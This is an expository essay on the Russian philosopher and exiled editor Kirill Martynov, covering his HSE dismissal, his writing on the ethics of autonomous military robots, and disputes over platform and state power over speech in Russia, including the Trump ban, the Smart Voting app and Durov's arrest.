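# Kirill Martynov on technology companies, platforms and political power

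## Who Kirill Martynov is and how he came to write about technology

Kirill Martynov (born 1981) is a Russian philosopher and journalist. He taught philosophy at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a state university in Moscow, from 2007 to 2020. Since April 2022 he has been editor-in-chief of Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile. He also co-founded the Free University, which teaches Russian students online and outside state control. His work on technology covers how the internet affects public life, whether machines should make decisions about people, and who should control the online services where people now argue about politics.

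### From philosophy of mind to a newspaper

Martynov graduated from the philosophy faculty of Moscow State University in 2003 and went on to a doctorate. His first subject was the analytic philosophy of mind, which by his account few people in Russia cared about at the time. In 2023 he told the Norwegian university newspaper Universitetsavisa, in *Russian editor and philosopher Kirill Martinov*, that the "hero" of his thesis was the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett thought that having a mind is a matter of what a physical system does, and that it makes sense to credit anything, even a chess computer, with beliefs and aims when this is the best way to predict its behaviour. Someone trained on Dennett is unlikely to find the idea of a machine that makes decisions absurd. This may partly explain Martynov's later interest in the subject, though he doesn't make the connection himself.

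At HSE he moved to political philosophy. His courses covered equality, democracy and justice, and twentieth-century authors such as John Rawls and Robert Nozick. Rawls held that the rules of a society are just if people would agree to them without knowing what place they would have in it. Nozick held that a state may do little more than protect people and their property. They disagreed partly over how much owners may do with their property, a question that also arises when private companies own the places where people talk politics.

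He became politics editor of Novaya Gazeta in 2014 and deputy to its editor-in-chief, Dmitry Muratov, in 2017, according to the Wilson Center's short biography, *Kirill Martynov*. A speaker's page on Sched, also titled *Kirill Martynov*, lists him as first deputy from 2019. For six years he worked at the newspaper while also teaching at a state university, although the state disliked the paper. Novaya Gazeta was an independent paper, founded in 1993 and known for its reporting on the Chechen wars and on corruption. Five of its journalists, including Anna Politkovskaya, were killed on the job, according to Universitetsavisa. Muratov received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

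### The dismissal from HSE

HSE let him go in August 2020, officially because it was offering fewer philosophy courses. Martynov says it was because of his politics.

By his account, Martynov posted political speeches by Vladimir Putin on Facebook, commented on them, and was then accused of breaking ethical rules. The university administration let him choose between deleting the posts and deleting every link between his profile and the university, and he deleted the links. Some months later, during a Zoom conference, he learned by email that he had lost his job. Ten colleagues lost their jobs in the same way.

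The Village, a Russian online magazine, reported that HSE described this more generally as a "reorganisation". It also reported that Viktor Gorbatov, another of the philosophers affected, told the student journal Doxa that the university meant to get rid of opposition-minded staff in particular and had put them on a list of "unreliable" people. HSE denied having a blacklist.

Both explanations could be true. If a department cuts courses, somebody still has to choose who goes, and the dispute is about how HSE chose. HSE had named Martynov one of its best teachers every year from 2016 to 2019, so weak teaching was probably not the reason. In *HSE's transformation into a Kremlin-controlled research institute*, an article for the exiled news site Meduza, Liutova (2023) describes a university that had started to dismiss employees for political remarks and had banned independent student media.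 Martynov's version therefore seems more likely, although this pattern cannot show why his particular contract lapsed, and he is the only source for the story of the Facebook ultimatum.

In that story, Martynov's employer pressured him over what he published on Facebook, which it could do without any control over the site. Facebook itself removed nothing.

Martynov, Viktor Gorbatov, Yulia Gorbatova and the law professor Elena Lukyanova responded by founding the Free University. In their founding statement, they argued that if the university could no longer be free, a new one was needed, and that the university was now separating from the state. They wanted to free teachers and students from "administrative dictate". They had already learned to work remotely during the pandemic, so they planned to teach from their homes and from libraries, and to hold summer schools. They hoped to charge students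 nothing and said they did not intend to compete with state universities. In 2023 Martynov said the Free University had about 55 free courses that semester, up to 200 teachers, and more than 10,000 students over three years.

### Exile and Novaya Gazeta Europe

Martynov kept minor teaching posts at two other universities until the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. He gave his last lecture two days after it began. The topic on the syllabus was Immanuel Kant's ethics, and he decided to be professional and teach it, taking every example from the war. A member of the administrative staff reported him. He lost the post the next day and left Russia within days.

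Novaya Gazeta stopped publishing in Moscow on 28 March 2022. Martynov says that planning for a successor abroad began the same day. "We had a choice," he told Universitetsavisa, "either to wait or to do something on our own." He met colleagues off the buses at the main station in Riga, the Latvian capital, and helped them find somewhere to stay and some money. Novaya Gazeta Europe, which is organisationally separate from the Moscow paper, went online on 7 April as a channel on Telegram, the messaging service. Its website and a YouTube channel followed on 20 April. Russia blocks the website. Martynov's paper has depended since its first day on the kind of companies he writes about, which gives him both practical knowledge and an interest in the outcome.

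In September 2022 the Russian state declared him a "foreign agent", as his paper reported in *Editor-in-chief of Novaya Gazeta. Europe Kirill Martynov declared 'foreign agent'* (2022). The label imposes restrictions and reporting duties on people the authorities consider to be under foreign influence. In 2023 the state declared the Free University and Novaya Gazeta Europe "undesirable", which in effect outlawed them in Russia. The Free University kept teaching students inside the country but had to hide their names, because the authorities could now prosecute people for attending a lecture.

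In September 2024 Russia's Investigative Committee opened a criminal case against Martynov for running an undesirable organisation, over both the newspaper and the university. BBC News Russian thought it was probably the first such case against the editor-in-chief of an "undesirable" outlet, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024). Martynov wrote on X that the case had "elements of comedy". He said that he had taught philosophy and worked in the media before the war, and that the state now equated both with organising criminal groups, although "my activity hasn't changed".

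However, Martynov said in the 2023 interview that he was ceasing to think of himself as an academic philosopher, because the problems he faced were no longer about philosophy.

### Platforms, tools, removals and borders

A **platform** is a privately owned online service that others use to publish and communicate under the owner's rules. When Novaya Gazeta Europe opened its Telegram channel, for example, its journalists wrote the news, but Telegram owned the service and set the terms for using it. Unlike a newspaper that prints its own pages, one that publishes on a platform answers to the platform's owner as well as to its readers and the law.

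How much this matters depends partly on what one thinks a technology is. According to the **neutral-tool view**, a technology has no politics of its own and only its users' purposes matter. Someone who holds this view would see no political difference between the Telegram channels of an exiled newspaper and a government propagandist except in what they publish. The view fits common sense, since the same service does carry both. The usual reply is that a service's rules, owners and design make some kinds of speech easier or more visible than others, whatever its users intend. This reply requires only that the choice of design makes some difference, not that technology decides political outcomes.

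**Deplatforming** is a platform's removal of a person, organisation or app from its service. The best-known example is Twitter's permanent suspension of Donald Trump's account in January 2021. What happened to Martynov at HSE was different, because his employer objected to posts that the platform had left up. Deplatforming also differs from a court's ban on a publication, because the company applies its own rules and the person removed may be able to appeal only to the company.

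**Digital sovereignty** is a state's claim to control the networks, data and online services used on its territory. Russia acts on such a claim when it blocks the website of a newspaper published in Riga. Democracies make similar claims, often to protect their citizens' data, so one can't judge whether a use of this power is good from the term alone. A state that wants something removed can block the service at the network or press the company to remove it. In the second case, deplatforming and digital sovereignty are hard to tell apart from outside.

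### Before the writing on technology

No essay by Martynov on the internet and politics from before 2016 is readily available, so it is unclear whether he then saw the internet as a tool of protest or as a force that changes politics. An essay from that period about philosophy itself is available, and it is a good introduction to how he argues.

Martynov's *Философия как оскорбление* ("Philosophy as Insult"), published in the journal Otechestvennye zapiski in 2014, begins with the place society gives philosophers. He writes that the powerful never openly deny that philosophy matters, but expect the philosopher to be something between a school official in charge of morals and a court troubadour. Socrates becomes a preacher of decency, and his modern representative is a lecturer in an old jacket who wonders how to pick up another half-time post without management noticing. Martynov himself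 held a post of roughly that rank.

He counters this picture with what he calls a hypothesis "or, better to say, axiom" that philosophy is possible only as insult. He defines philosophy as a Western social institution whose purpose is to destroy doxa, the Greek word for what everyone takes to be obviously true. People do not enjoy losing such beliefs, so any real philosophy will offend them. Philosophy would therefore end when its thoughts became pleasant to hear, with all the philosophers shut away in purpose-built premises and buried in public councils and university departments. He adds that fortunately this process is not yet complete.

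The examples supporting the thesis are historical and often very funny. Athens executed Socrates, who had used leading questions to tell his fellow citizens they were idiots. Descartes insulted a thousand years of Christian learning by saying that clear and distinct ideas were enough. Spinoza scandalised Christians and Jews by reading the Bible as a historical text written by human beings. Kant told the public to use its own reason, then published books that most people could not get through.

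Martynov spends longest on the Cynics, the ancient Greek school of Diogenes, who used insulting acts as arguments. They believed that happiness requires depending on nothing, whether state, family, property or other people's opinions. They also held that a person frees himself from a convention by breaking it in public, which shows that it was only a convention. In one story Martynov retells, Alexander the Great offers to rebuild the philosophers' ruined city and they decline, since the next Alexander would only destroy it again. Their refusal insults him by showing that he has no power over them, because he has nothing to give them or take from them. Martynov also draws a tactical lesson from the school. While a skilfully performed indecency holds everyone's attention, progressive ideas can slip past the bewildered public. He adds that the Cynics, unlike Lenin, did this without violence.

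Philosophers insult one another too, and Martynov begins his account of this with Aristotle, who opens the *Metaphysics* by listing the errors of all his predecessors. If one of them had found the true philosophy, Aristotle's own work would have been unnecessary. Every ambitious philosopher since has also had to show that earlier ones were wrong, and Martynov traces the insults from Schopenhauer's attacks on Hegel to Nietzsche's on Schopenhauer and beyond. Telling a philosopher that he isn't really thinking works as an insult, while calling him poor, vain or even stupid has no effect.

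Martynov calls his thesis an axiom instead of proving it, and he chooses all his cases to fit. He passes quickly over periods that fit badly, crediting the Christian Middle Ages with barely one original idea, the doctrine that thought cannot grasp God. Even if all philosophy offends, many other things do too, so the essay gives no way to tell a Diogenes from a man who merely enjoys upsetting people. Anyone who writes rules for public speech needs that distinction, but the essay was not meant to supply it, and it would be rash to read a view about platforms into it. The essay, which came six years before HSE took away his post, does show a settled suspicion of institutions that make thinkers harmless by giving them a respectable place.

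Martynov again attacks what everyone takes for granted in his first known remarks on the internet, which come from a later lecture on technology and ethics that HSE excerpted as *Ethics 2.0*. He said that the internet, and above all the mobile internet, had already changed how people communicate, and that nobody had reflected on it. The sum of human knowledge now fits in a teenager's pocket, he said, and people behave as if it always had. This is hard to reconcile with the view that technology is a neutral tool, since it describes a technology changing a culture without anyone intending or even noticing the change. But he was talking about culture, and he left out who owns the networks. He went on to discuss machines that act on their own, also the subject of his 2019 article on military robots, *Этика автономных машин* ("The Ethics of Autonomous Machines").

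## Machines that take decisions: the lecture and the 2019 article on military robots

### The lecture

Martynov gave his lecture, *Ethics 2.0: Why Machines Should Learn to Make Difficult Decisions*, at a conference on the ethics of technology while he was an associate professor at HSE. HSE's excerpt is undated, but he discusses the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, first published in 2015, and he lost his post in August 2020, so he must have spoken between those dates.

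Martynov complained that mass culture misleads people whenever they talk about machines that can act on their own. He had searched Google for "war machines" and got more than 60 million results. He said people go back to the film *Terminator*, and if they don't expect a war with machines, they expect machines to take all the jobs. He thought both ideas distract from the real problems.

Martynov took his example of a real problem from Harari's *Homo Deus*. So far only human beings have acted in history, as soldiers, voters and economic agents, but Harari expects other systems to join them and take decisions that change society. He also expects people to stop believing that only a human being can be a subject, someone who acts for himself. Martynov called this "a real risk", much more serious than "primitive fantasies about war between humans and machines".

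Harari makes two predictions here, and one could come true without the other. A bank's software could turn down loans for years without any customer thinking of it as a person. The power to decide is what matters politically, since the customer goes without the loan either way. Martynov also dismisses the fear about jobs too quickly. Harari argues in the same book that states came to value ordinary people partly because they needed them as soldiers and workers. If so, mass unemployment is one way people would lose their place as actors.

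The lecture's title is more favourable to machines than this warning, and HSE says Martynov also described how people are helping robots to understand what is good and what is not. The title and the warning are consistent if machines are going to take decisions regardless of what people want, because people would then need to teach them. Martynov makes a similar assumption about war in his 2019 article.

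### The case for military robots, and Kant's reply

"The Ethics of Autonomous Machines" appeared in an issue of the Russian philosophy journal *Logos* devoted to war. It is about **autonomous weapons**, which select and attack targets without a human decision in each case. Some existing machines come close. *Man against Machine* (Lipova, 2021), a survey of the Russian and Western debate, describes a South Korean sentry robot on the border with North Korea that can recognise an intruder and aim at him, though an operator still has to confirm the shot.

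Martynov regards military robots as an inevitable stage of modern warfare, because they will give an army a critical advantage. Lipova found general agreement among experts that the development can't be reversed. But states do sometimes give up useful weapons. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had used them on any scale. The ban is only weak evidence against inevitability, because robots are far more useful than blinding lasers.

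He then sets out the utilitarian case for military robots. A **utilitarian argument** judges an act or policy by its total consequences for welfare, so a utilitarian may find the robots permissible if "non-human combat" would keep the number of human victims as low as possible. Others have made stronger claims. According to Lipova, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that artificial intelligence will make war more humane, and the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh would rather have a good robot that kills only those who deserve it than a bad man willing to kill the innocent.

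The utilitarian permission depends on Martynov's "if". The Russian legal scholar N. A. Sinyaeva, also in Lipova's survey, warns that states with such weapons may use force more readily and attack more often. If robots halved the deaths in an average war but governments started three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half. Nobody knows the real numbers, so nobody can yet check whether Martynov's condition holds.

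Martynov answers the utilitarian with an argument from Kant. A **deontological argument** judges an act by duties and by who acts, not only by its consequences. For Kant, a person is a moral agent because he can ask whether everyone could act on his principle, and can refuse to act on it if they could not. A soldier ordered to shoot a prisoner can refuse in this way, while a robot can hold its fire only because it is programmed to. Martynov concludes that Kant's ethics can accommodate the common intuition that a person's decision to kill another person differs significantly from a machine's. Benossi and Bernecker (2024), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, agree at least that robots cannot meet Kant's standards for a moral agent.

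A human being decides in advance which pattern of behaviour should draw a military robot's attack. According to The Conversation's *Lethal autonomous robots*, this makes the robot "no different, in essence", from a drone with a pilot. One can therefore object that the machine never decides to kill. But the person who chooses the pattern doesn't know who will match it, and never considers whether to kill that particular person. Human approval of each shot may not help much either. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Lipova cites, says that operators under time pressure mostly accept the computer's recommendations and suppress their doubts. If he is right, a weapon can be autonomous in practice while a person formally takes every decision.

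Martynov denies that robots are moral agents in the full sense. He compares them to animals, as borderline agents at the edge of the "moral community", the circle of those to whom moral rules apply. Kant thought that we have no direct duties to animals but should not be cruel to them, because cruelty to animals makes us callous towards people. The comparison helps with responsibility, because when a dog bites a child we blame the owner, even though the dog acted by itself. It doesn't help with much else, since animals are brought into the moral community mainly because they can suffer, and that concern doesn't arise for a sentry robot. Kant's point about callousness may apply better to robots. One could ask what happens to a society that no longer has to send anyone to fight, and Martynov asks a similar question next.

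### A city without casualties

The debate so far has been about killing, but Martynov hypothesizes that robots would not need to kill anyone to defeat an enemy. He argues that if nobody dies in a war, there is no reason to exclude non-combatants from it or to sue for peace. War would blur into police work, with unpredictable risks.

In a hypothetical example, which is not Martynov's own, an army takes a city of half a million people with several thousand robots. On the first day the robots surround the barracks, jam the radios and take away the defenders' rifles. A human soldier might shoot a man who reaches into his coat, for fear of being shot first. A robot can wait and see, because losing it costs only money.

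In the second week someone starts smashing robots at night, so the robots stop everyone who is out after dark. Later they stop the people who feed the saboteurs, and then the people who organise a strike at the power station. Unlike a commander with ordinary troops, this commander doesn't have to think about how many civilians might die at each step, because the worst a robot does to a baker on her way to work is hold her by the arm for an hour.

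By now the army is checking identities, enforcing curfews and making arrests, as police do. But police in a decent state answer to courts, and soldiers eventually want to go home. Nobody at headquarters decided to detain the baker, so she has nobody to argue with. And because there are no funerals in the occupier's own towns, people there aren't led to ask when the war will end.

Martynov says that utilitarian analysis overlooks this possibility, and that the main problem with these weapons is their autonomy rather than their potential to kill. The first claim is fair against a utilitarian who counts only deaths, but not against utilitarianism in general, which is about welfare and so has to count the baker's lost hour and her fear of the next one. The Italian philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini reached a conclusion similar to Martynov's by considering only consequences. According to Lipova,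 he argued in 2016 that autonomous systems would destabilise the world even without any lethal element, and that using them would remove obstacles to starting a war.

The claim about autonomy also needs a qualification, because in the imagined city the lack of deaths removes the commander's reasons for restraint, and remotely controlled robots could avoid deaths too. Autonomy matters because the occupier no longer needs the cooperation of thousands of people, who sometimes refuse. The KGB's own special forces did so when the leaders of the August 1991 coup in Moscow wanted to storm the parliament building. Martynov's scenario is frightening because it combines a war without deaths with an army that cannot refuse, and he is wrong if he means that such an army would be enough on its own.

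In the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, an AI-enabled system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Those strikes were lethal and people formally took the decisions, so they aren't a direct test of Martynov's hypothesis.

### Is there really no reason to stop?

Martynov's weakest step is from "no one dies" to "no reason" to spare civilians or make peace, because death is only one of the harms of war. The occupier has to buy, power and repair the robots, may face sanctions, and may find that a city under permanent curfew produces very little. The people of the city have lost their freedom and perhaps their property, so they have good reason to want the war to end. It may also be hard to win without killing. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, asks whether war becomes costless once machines replace people,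 or whether its logic still demands human sacrifice. A government that has lost only machines might build more, and its enemy would then be tempted to threaten people. In that case, Martynov's hypothesis fails before the question of stopping the war comes up.

There are also legal reasons. The rule against attacking civilians was written with violence in mind, and a lawyer could argue that holding someone by the arm is not an attack. But the Fourth Geneva Convention also restricts what an occupier may do to civilians without killing them. It forbids collective punishment, for example, and allows internment only where security makes it absolutely necessary. So the baker has rights even if nobody in her city dies. The occupier may not respect them, though, and the experts in Lipova's survey doubt that the existing law of war is adequate for autonomous weapons.

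Kant, on whom Martynov himself draws, also provides a moral reason. If we may not treat people merely as means, we may not do so with harmless robots either. Just war theory, the branch of ethics about when and how one may fight, protects non-combatants on similar grounds. Whether it still fits modern wars was disputed in Martynov's issue of *Logos*. Afanasov (2019), in *New Wars, Old Ethics*, considers it the most useful approach, while *The Post-Contemporaneity of War*, which sums up the issue, concludes that it often lags behind the facts. Since Martynov accepts so much of Kant, his "no reason" is best read as a prediction about what will move governments, not a claim about what is right.

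The prediction has some support. Public opposition has been one of the main restraints on war, and deaths have done much to cause it. PEEP's *Is the risk of death necessary to make politicians think twice*, a British teaching text, gives the example of Vietnam, where television showed Americans their dead soldiers coming home in body bags and public protest helped to end the war. The later American war in Afghanistan killed far fewer Americans (about 2,400 soldiers, against some 58,000 in Vietnam) and lasted twenty years. But the United States left in 2021, after several years in which few of its soldiers had died there, so governments can evidently have other reasons to end a war. The claim that they would have fewer and weaker reasons to stop would be easier to defend than the claim that they would have "no reason", and it would be enough to support Martynov's warning.

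Robots may not be the only cause of the blurring between war and policing. In *Global Sovereignty and the Moral Degradation of War* (2020), Kashnikov, who taught at the same university as Martynov, traces the present transformation of war to the rise of a global sovereign power. If he is right, removing the robots would not restore the old boundary between war and policing.

Some people would welcome what Martynov fears. In *Firing, Forgetting*, MacIntosh (2014) defends automating the making and enforcement of law as well as war. He points out that people can design machines without human biases and other failings. A robot would presumably not take a bribe from the baker or beat her up for being rude. But it would also apply the occupier's rules without bias, and she objects to the rules themselves. MacIntosh's case is strongest where the rules are good and someone can still correct them,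 and both conditions are rare under military occupation.

### The proposed ban

Martynov mentions the movements to ban "killer robots", but his argument doesn't depend on theirs. In *Heed the Call* (2018), Human Rights Watch called a ban a moral and legal imperative. Its legal argument relies on the Martens clause of the 1899 Hague Convention, under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in war even where no specific rule does. Martynov and the campaigners both object to leaving the decision to a machine, but the campaigners are mainly concerned with machines that kill, while Martynov's worst case is a war in which the machines don't kill people.

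The effect of a ban would therefore depend heavily on its wording. A treaty against *lethal* autonomous weapons, the term diplomats have generally used, would leave the robots in the imagined city legal. Human Rights Watch defines the weapons more broadly, as robots that can select targets and use force without human intervention. That definition would cover the machine that grabs the baker, though probably not one that only films her and blocks the road.

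There is no treaty of either kind. States have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations agreement that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. Shortly before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that its 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban. In a statement, the International Committee of the Red Cross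 (ICRC, 2026) regretted the outcome and renewed its call for binding rules.

### Is a robot a tool?

Martynov's argument also bears on the view that technology is a neutral tool and only its users' purposes matter politically. He doesn't make this connection in his summary of the article, so what follows is an inference.

Harari now rejects the neutral-tool view outright. He says that artificial intelligence is an active agent and no longer just a tool, and compares it to a knife that will soon decide whom to kill, as reported in Nasha Niva's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). A defender of the view can answer that somebody made the knife and somebody switched it on. This answer is less effective against the example of the occupied city. Even if the robots there did exactly what their owner wanted, and he sincerely wanted to spare lives, the occupation might still spread to everyone and go on for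 years because the robots made it easy to continue. The owner would remain responsible for staying, but someone who considered only his purposes when he sent the robots in would not have foreseen this outcome.

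## Platforms and states: from the Trump ban to the Telegram cases

Martynov's known statements about power over public speech are mostly about the Russian state. His newspaper reaches its readers through companies such as Telegram and Google, but no column or transcript is readily available in which he argues about the ban on Donald Trump, the removal of Alexei Navalny's voting app or the arrest of Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov. None is readily available on Elon Musk, Palantir or the AI companies either. Other Russian journalists and politicians used such cases to argue about whether companies or governments have more power over what people can say, and Martynov's remarks about the state are relevant to that dispute.

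### What Martynov says about the state

Martynov's fullest account comes from a lecture he gave at Södertörn University in Sweden in November 2022, which Baltic Worlds summarised in *Russian journalism in Exile* (2023). "Limiting freedom of speech was the first step towards this dictatorship," he said. By his account, Putin had spent the years since the annexation of Crimea in 2014 erasing independent institutions and passing laws against free speech, and when he invaded Ukraine, nobody in Russia could stop him. Martynov said that 20 million people had voted against giving Putin more power but had no representation in parliament.

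He illustrated how the laws work with the Russian army's retreat from Kherson that month. A journalist in Russia could neither welcome the retreat, which counted as criticising the war, nor regret it, which counted as criticising the army. Since the only safe course under such rules is to write nothing, the state hardly needs to check articles before publication.

However, Martynov did not blame censorship alone. He said that many Russians prefer to go on "sleepwalking" rather than know about the war, since anyone who doubts the official version also has to face the danger to himself, his family and his country. If he is right, giving Russians access to independent news would not be enough to make them read it.

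The restrictions he describes were arguably not the first step. In 2001, long before Crimea, the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV, then the leading independent television channel. The state needed no new speech law to do this. Martynov said that Novaya Gazeta carried Apple advertisements in its early days, but that after it opposed the first Chechen war, the state isolated it and it could no longer sell advertising space. In both cases the state put pressure on the press through businesses, as it later did with platforms.

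In the lecture, Martynov's remedy was to keep reporting with the help of anonymous journalists still inside Russia. He proposed no rules for platforms. He said that 3–4 million Russians a month still found his paper's site although the state had blocked it. The Moscow paper had that many readers *each day* just after the invasion, so the block may have greatly reduced readership. However, the first days of a war attract exceptional numbers, and daily counts include many of the same people returning. He was not optimistic. Colleagues from Belarus had told him that they once had secret reporters too, but that all of them were now gone.

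### The ban on Trump

Twitter permanently suspended Trump's account on 8 January 2021, two days after his supporters attacked the US Capitol. It said his posts might incite more violence. Many Russians who had no sympathy for Trump were outraged. In *For Russians, Trump's Twitter Ban Gets Lost in Translation*, published in The Moscow Times, Sergey Radchenko described a "real furor" among bloggers, journalists and politicians, most of whom condemned the ban.

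Navalny, then the best-known leader of the Russian opposition, called Twitter's ban on Trump "an unacceptable act of censorship", according to DW's *Russia's Navalny slams Trump Twitter ban* (2021). He predicted that enemies of free speech everywhere would use the precedent whenever they wanted to silence someone, saying that even Trump had been blocked. He accepted that Twitter was a private company, but added that private companies in Russia and China had often helped the state to censor. He wanted Twitter to leave decisions about bans to a committee whose members were publicly known and whose rulings could be appealed.

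The prediction about precedent is the weaker argument. Russia had been blocking websites for years and had blocked LinkedIn in 2016, so it hardly needed an American example. Navalny's complaint about procedure is stronger. A handful of executives had decided whether a president could use one of the main places where people discuss politics, and nobody outside the company could overrule them. Trump's return in November 2022 also depended on who owned the company, since Musk had bought Twitter and wanted him back.

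But Trump could still call a press conference, and Twitter could not arrest him or anyone who repeated what he said. In Martynov's Kherson example, a journalist who says the wrong thing may go to prison. Both can reasonably be called "censorship", but sharing a word doesn't make the two powers comparable.

### The voting app

Eight months later Navalny was in prison and his allies were running an app, Smart Voting, that advised people in each district how to vote out the Kremlin's candidate. Apple and Google removed it from their stores in September 2021, as the polls opened in the parliamentary election. According to PEN America's *Russia Effectively Blackmailed Apple, Google Into Removing Voting App*, Russian officials had threatened individual company employees with criminal charges.

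Navalny said he was less surprised by how Putin had forged the results than by "how obediently the almighty Big Tech turned into his accomplices", according to The Moscow Times' *Navalny Accuses Google, Apple of Becoming Putin's 'Accomplices'*. Telegram also disabled the Smart Voting bot, an automated account that gave the same advice. Durov cited Russia's ban on campaigning during the vote.

In January a company had overruled a president, but in September Apple and Google obeyed a government that had no stake in either company. Apple was then worth more than two trillion dollars and could have paid any plausible fine, but it couldn't protect an employee in Moscow from prison. The outcome depended on whether the company had people or property within the state's reach, so economic size is a poor measure of who would win such a conflict.

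PEN America and Navalny differ on whether the companies were accomplices who chose to help or blackmail victims who gave in to a threat. The threat was real, and it would be harsh to ask an employee to go to prison for an app. But Apple and Google had some choice about whether to keep staff in Moscow who could be used as hostages.

The app also shows that the danger can come from private and state power together. Apple allowed iPhone users to install apps only from its own store. If Russians had been getting their apps from a hundred different places, officials would have had to threaten a hundred companies. Apple's control over its phones made the state's job easier, even though Apple hadn't set up its store for that purpose.

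### Wartime blocks and over-compliance

After the invasion the state blocked Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, and in 2024 it began to block YouTube. By July 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025), Russians could hardly reach popular foreign platforms without a VPN, a service that hides which sites a person visits. Experienced users installed several VPNs, but on some days none of them worked.

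Editors in exile also lost readers on services that the Russian state didn't run, and many blamed the companies. The best evidence comes from *Can Big Tech Contribute to Breaking Putin's Censorship?* (2024), by the International Republican Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad. The institute interviewed representatives of 16 independent Russian media and civil-society organisations between June and August 2023, then sorted their answers by theme.

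| Problem since the invasion | Organisations reporting it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| At least one harm to their online presence | 16 |
| Falling traffic or growth on Western social media | 14 |
| Loss of important software, online tools or equipment | 11 |
| Little or no access to some advertising services | 11 |
| New problems with Google's search engine | 6 |
| Notice from a platform that it had restricted their content | 5 |

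These figures measure how common the complaints were among some prominent organisations, not how much the platforms removed, and the institute had no comparison group. The interviewees often didn't know why their numbers had fallen. Ten guessed that their posts had broken a platform's rules, perhaps because they showed violence or used terms that Kremlin-backed accounts also used. Eleven suspected the Russian state, and nine thought that followers might have left for fear of the new laws. This last explanation fits what Martynov said about people who would rather not know.

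Part of the problem was **over-compliance**, when a company removes or restricts more than the law or a state requires. In March 2022 the digital-rights group Access Now asked the US government to exempt personal communication over the internet from its sanctions on Russia, and the government soon did. Technology companies kept leaving anyway, and about 180 withdrew, suspended or cut back their operations. The sanctions did not require all of this, but companies also feared for their reputations and weren't sure what the law allowed. For a small newspaper that opposed the war, losing its tools this way was much the same as a ban.

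The institute says this exodus greatly helped Kremlin-backed disinformation, and cites a study for the European Commission in which the audience of Kremlin-backed accounts grew by 31 percent in the first year of the war. The growth alone is weak evidence that the exodus helped, since a major war draws attention to all kinds of Russian accounts. The study itself blamed the platforms for applying their measures inconsistently.

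Some interviewees thought their opponents had used the platforms' own rules against them. One organisation spent a year under restrictions on Instagram and Facebook for anti-war posts that, by its account, broke no written rule. It blamed complaints from bots combined with automatic moderation. Another described bot attacks that led to penalties for two- or three-year-old posts about Covid. If these organisations were right about the bots, someone could silence a Russian newspaper on an American platform without any authority over the company.

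Google's search engine may have helped the censors too. The interviewees said that when Russia blocks a site, fewer people open it or stay on it, and Google's software treats this as a sign of poor quality and ranks the site lower, so even fewer people find it. Lev Gershenzon, a former head of Yandex News, thought the reverse happened to Tsargrad, a pro-Kremlin outlet that YouTube had blocked in 2020. A recommendation service belonging to Yandex, the largest Russian search engine, sent Tsargrad many readers. Google's software then treated this traffic as a sign of popularity and promoted the outlet to more than 23 million users in June 2023 alone.

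Outsiders can't fully check this explanation because Google keeps the details of its ranking secret. If it is broadly correct, Google was magnifying the effect of state censorship even though nobody there had decided to favour the Kremlin. Its software counted clicks regardless of why people had or hadn't clicked. Google could change this, and Tsargrad stopped appearing in its recommendations in November 2023, though other propaganda outlets remained.

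Some companies helped the censors more directly. In May 2024 Russian and foreign civil-society groups used an *Open letter to YouTube and Google* (2024), published by OVD-Info, to ask the companies to stop helping Roskomnadzor, the Russian state's internet censor. The state began to block YouTube that year anyway, so whatever cooperation there had been did not protect the service for long.

By the first half of 2025, YouTube's traffic from Russia had fallen to 20 percent of its earlier level, according to Global Voices' *How Russian opposition media continue broadcasting from abroad* (2025). The real loss of viewers was probably smaller, because viewers who use a VPN appear to be in another country. The drop was still bad news for Martynov, who in a 2023 interview with Universitetsavisa had asked Western universities to give lectures for his Russian students, for instance on YouTube.

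Tikhon Dzyadko, editor-in-chief of the exiled channel TV Rain, thinks the big technology companies could easily get round the blocks. "They just don't want to," he said, though he admitted that he was no technical expert. Telegram is a precedent, since it stayed available to most Russian users through a two-year ban that began in 2018, but the state has since made internet providers install much better filtering equipment. Getting round the blocks would probably be harder for YouTube now, though it is difficult to say how much harder until the company tries.

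### Telegram and Durov

Telegram mattered to the exiled press more than any other platform. When Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram, most of the institute's interviewees shifted their attention to Telegram, TikTok and VKontakte, the Russian equivalent of Facebook. Some ranked the Western platforms a close second to Telegram. Durov had also founded VKontakte, but he lost control of it in 2014 and left Russia. He said he had refused to give the security services data about Ukrainian protesters. VKontakte's later owners were on better terms with the Kremlin.

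French police arrested Durov at Le Bourget airport near Paris in August 2024. The French press expected charges connected with terrorism, fraud, drug trafficking and other crimes, on the grounds that Telegram did too little to moderate its users. Meduza collected the first reactions in *A gift to Vladimir Putin* (2024). Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, recalled that he had once asked Durov why he wouldn't cooperate with law enforcement and warned him that this would cause him serious problems in any country.

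Medvedev was obviously pleased to say this about France, but democracies do also put pressure on platforms, and the pressure works. A month after the arrest, Telegram announced that it would give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, if it received a valid legal request. The French case still differs from the threats over the voting app, because Durov had lawyers and an independent court, and almost every country punishes some of the alleged crimes. One can object to the arrest on the ground that the owner of a service should not answer personally for what its users do, without thinking that France behaved like Russia.

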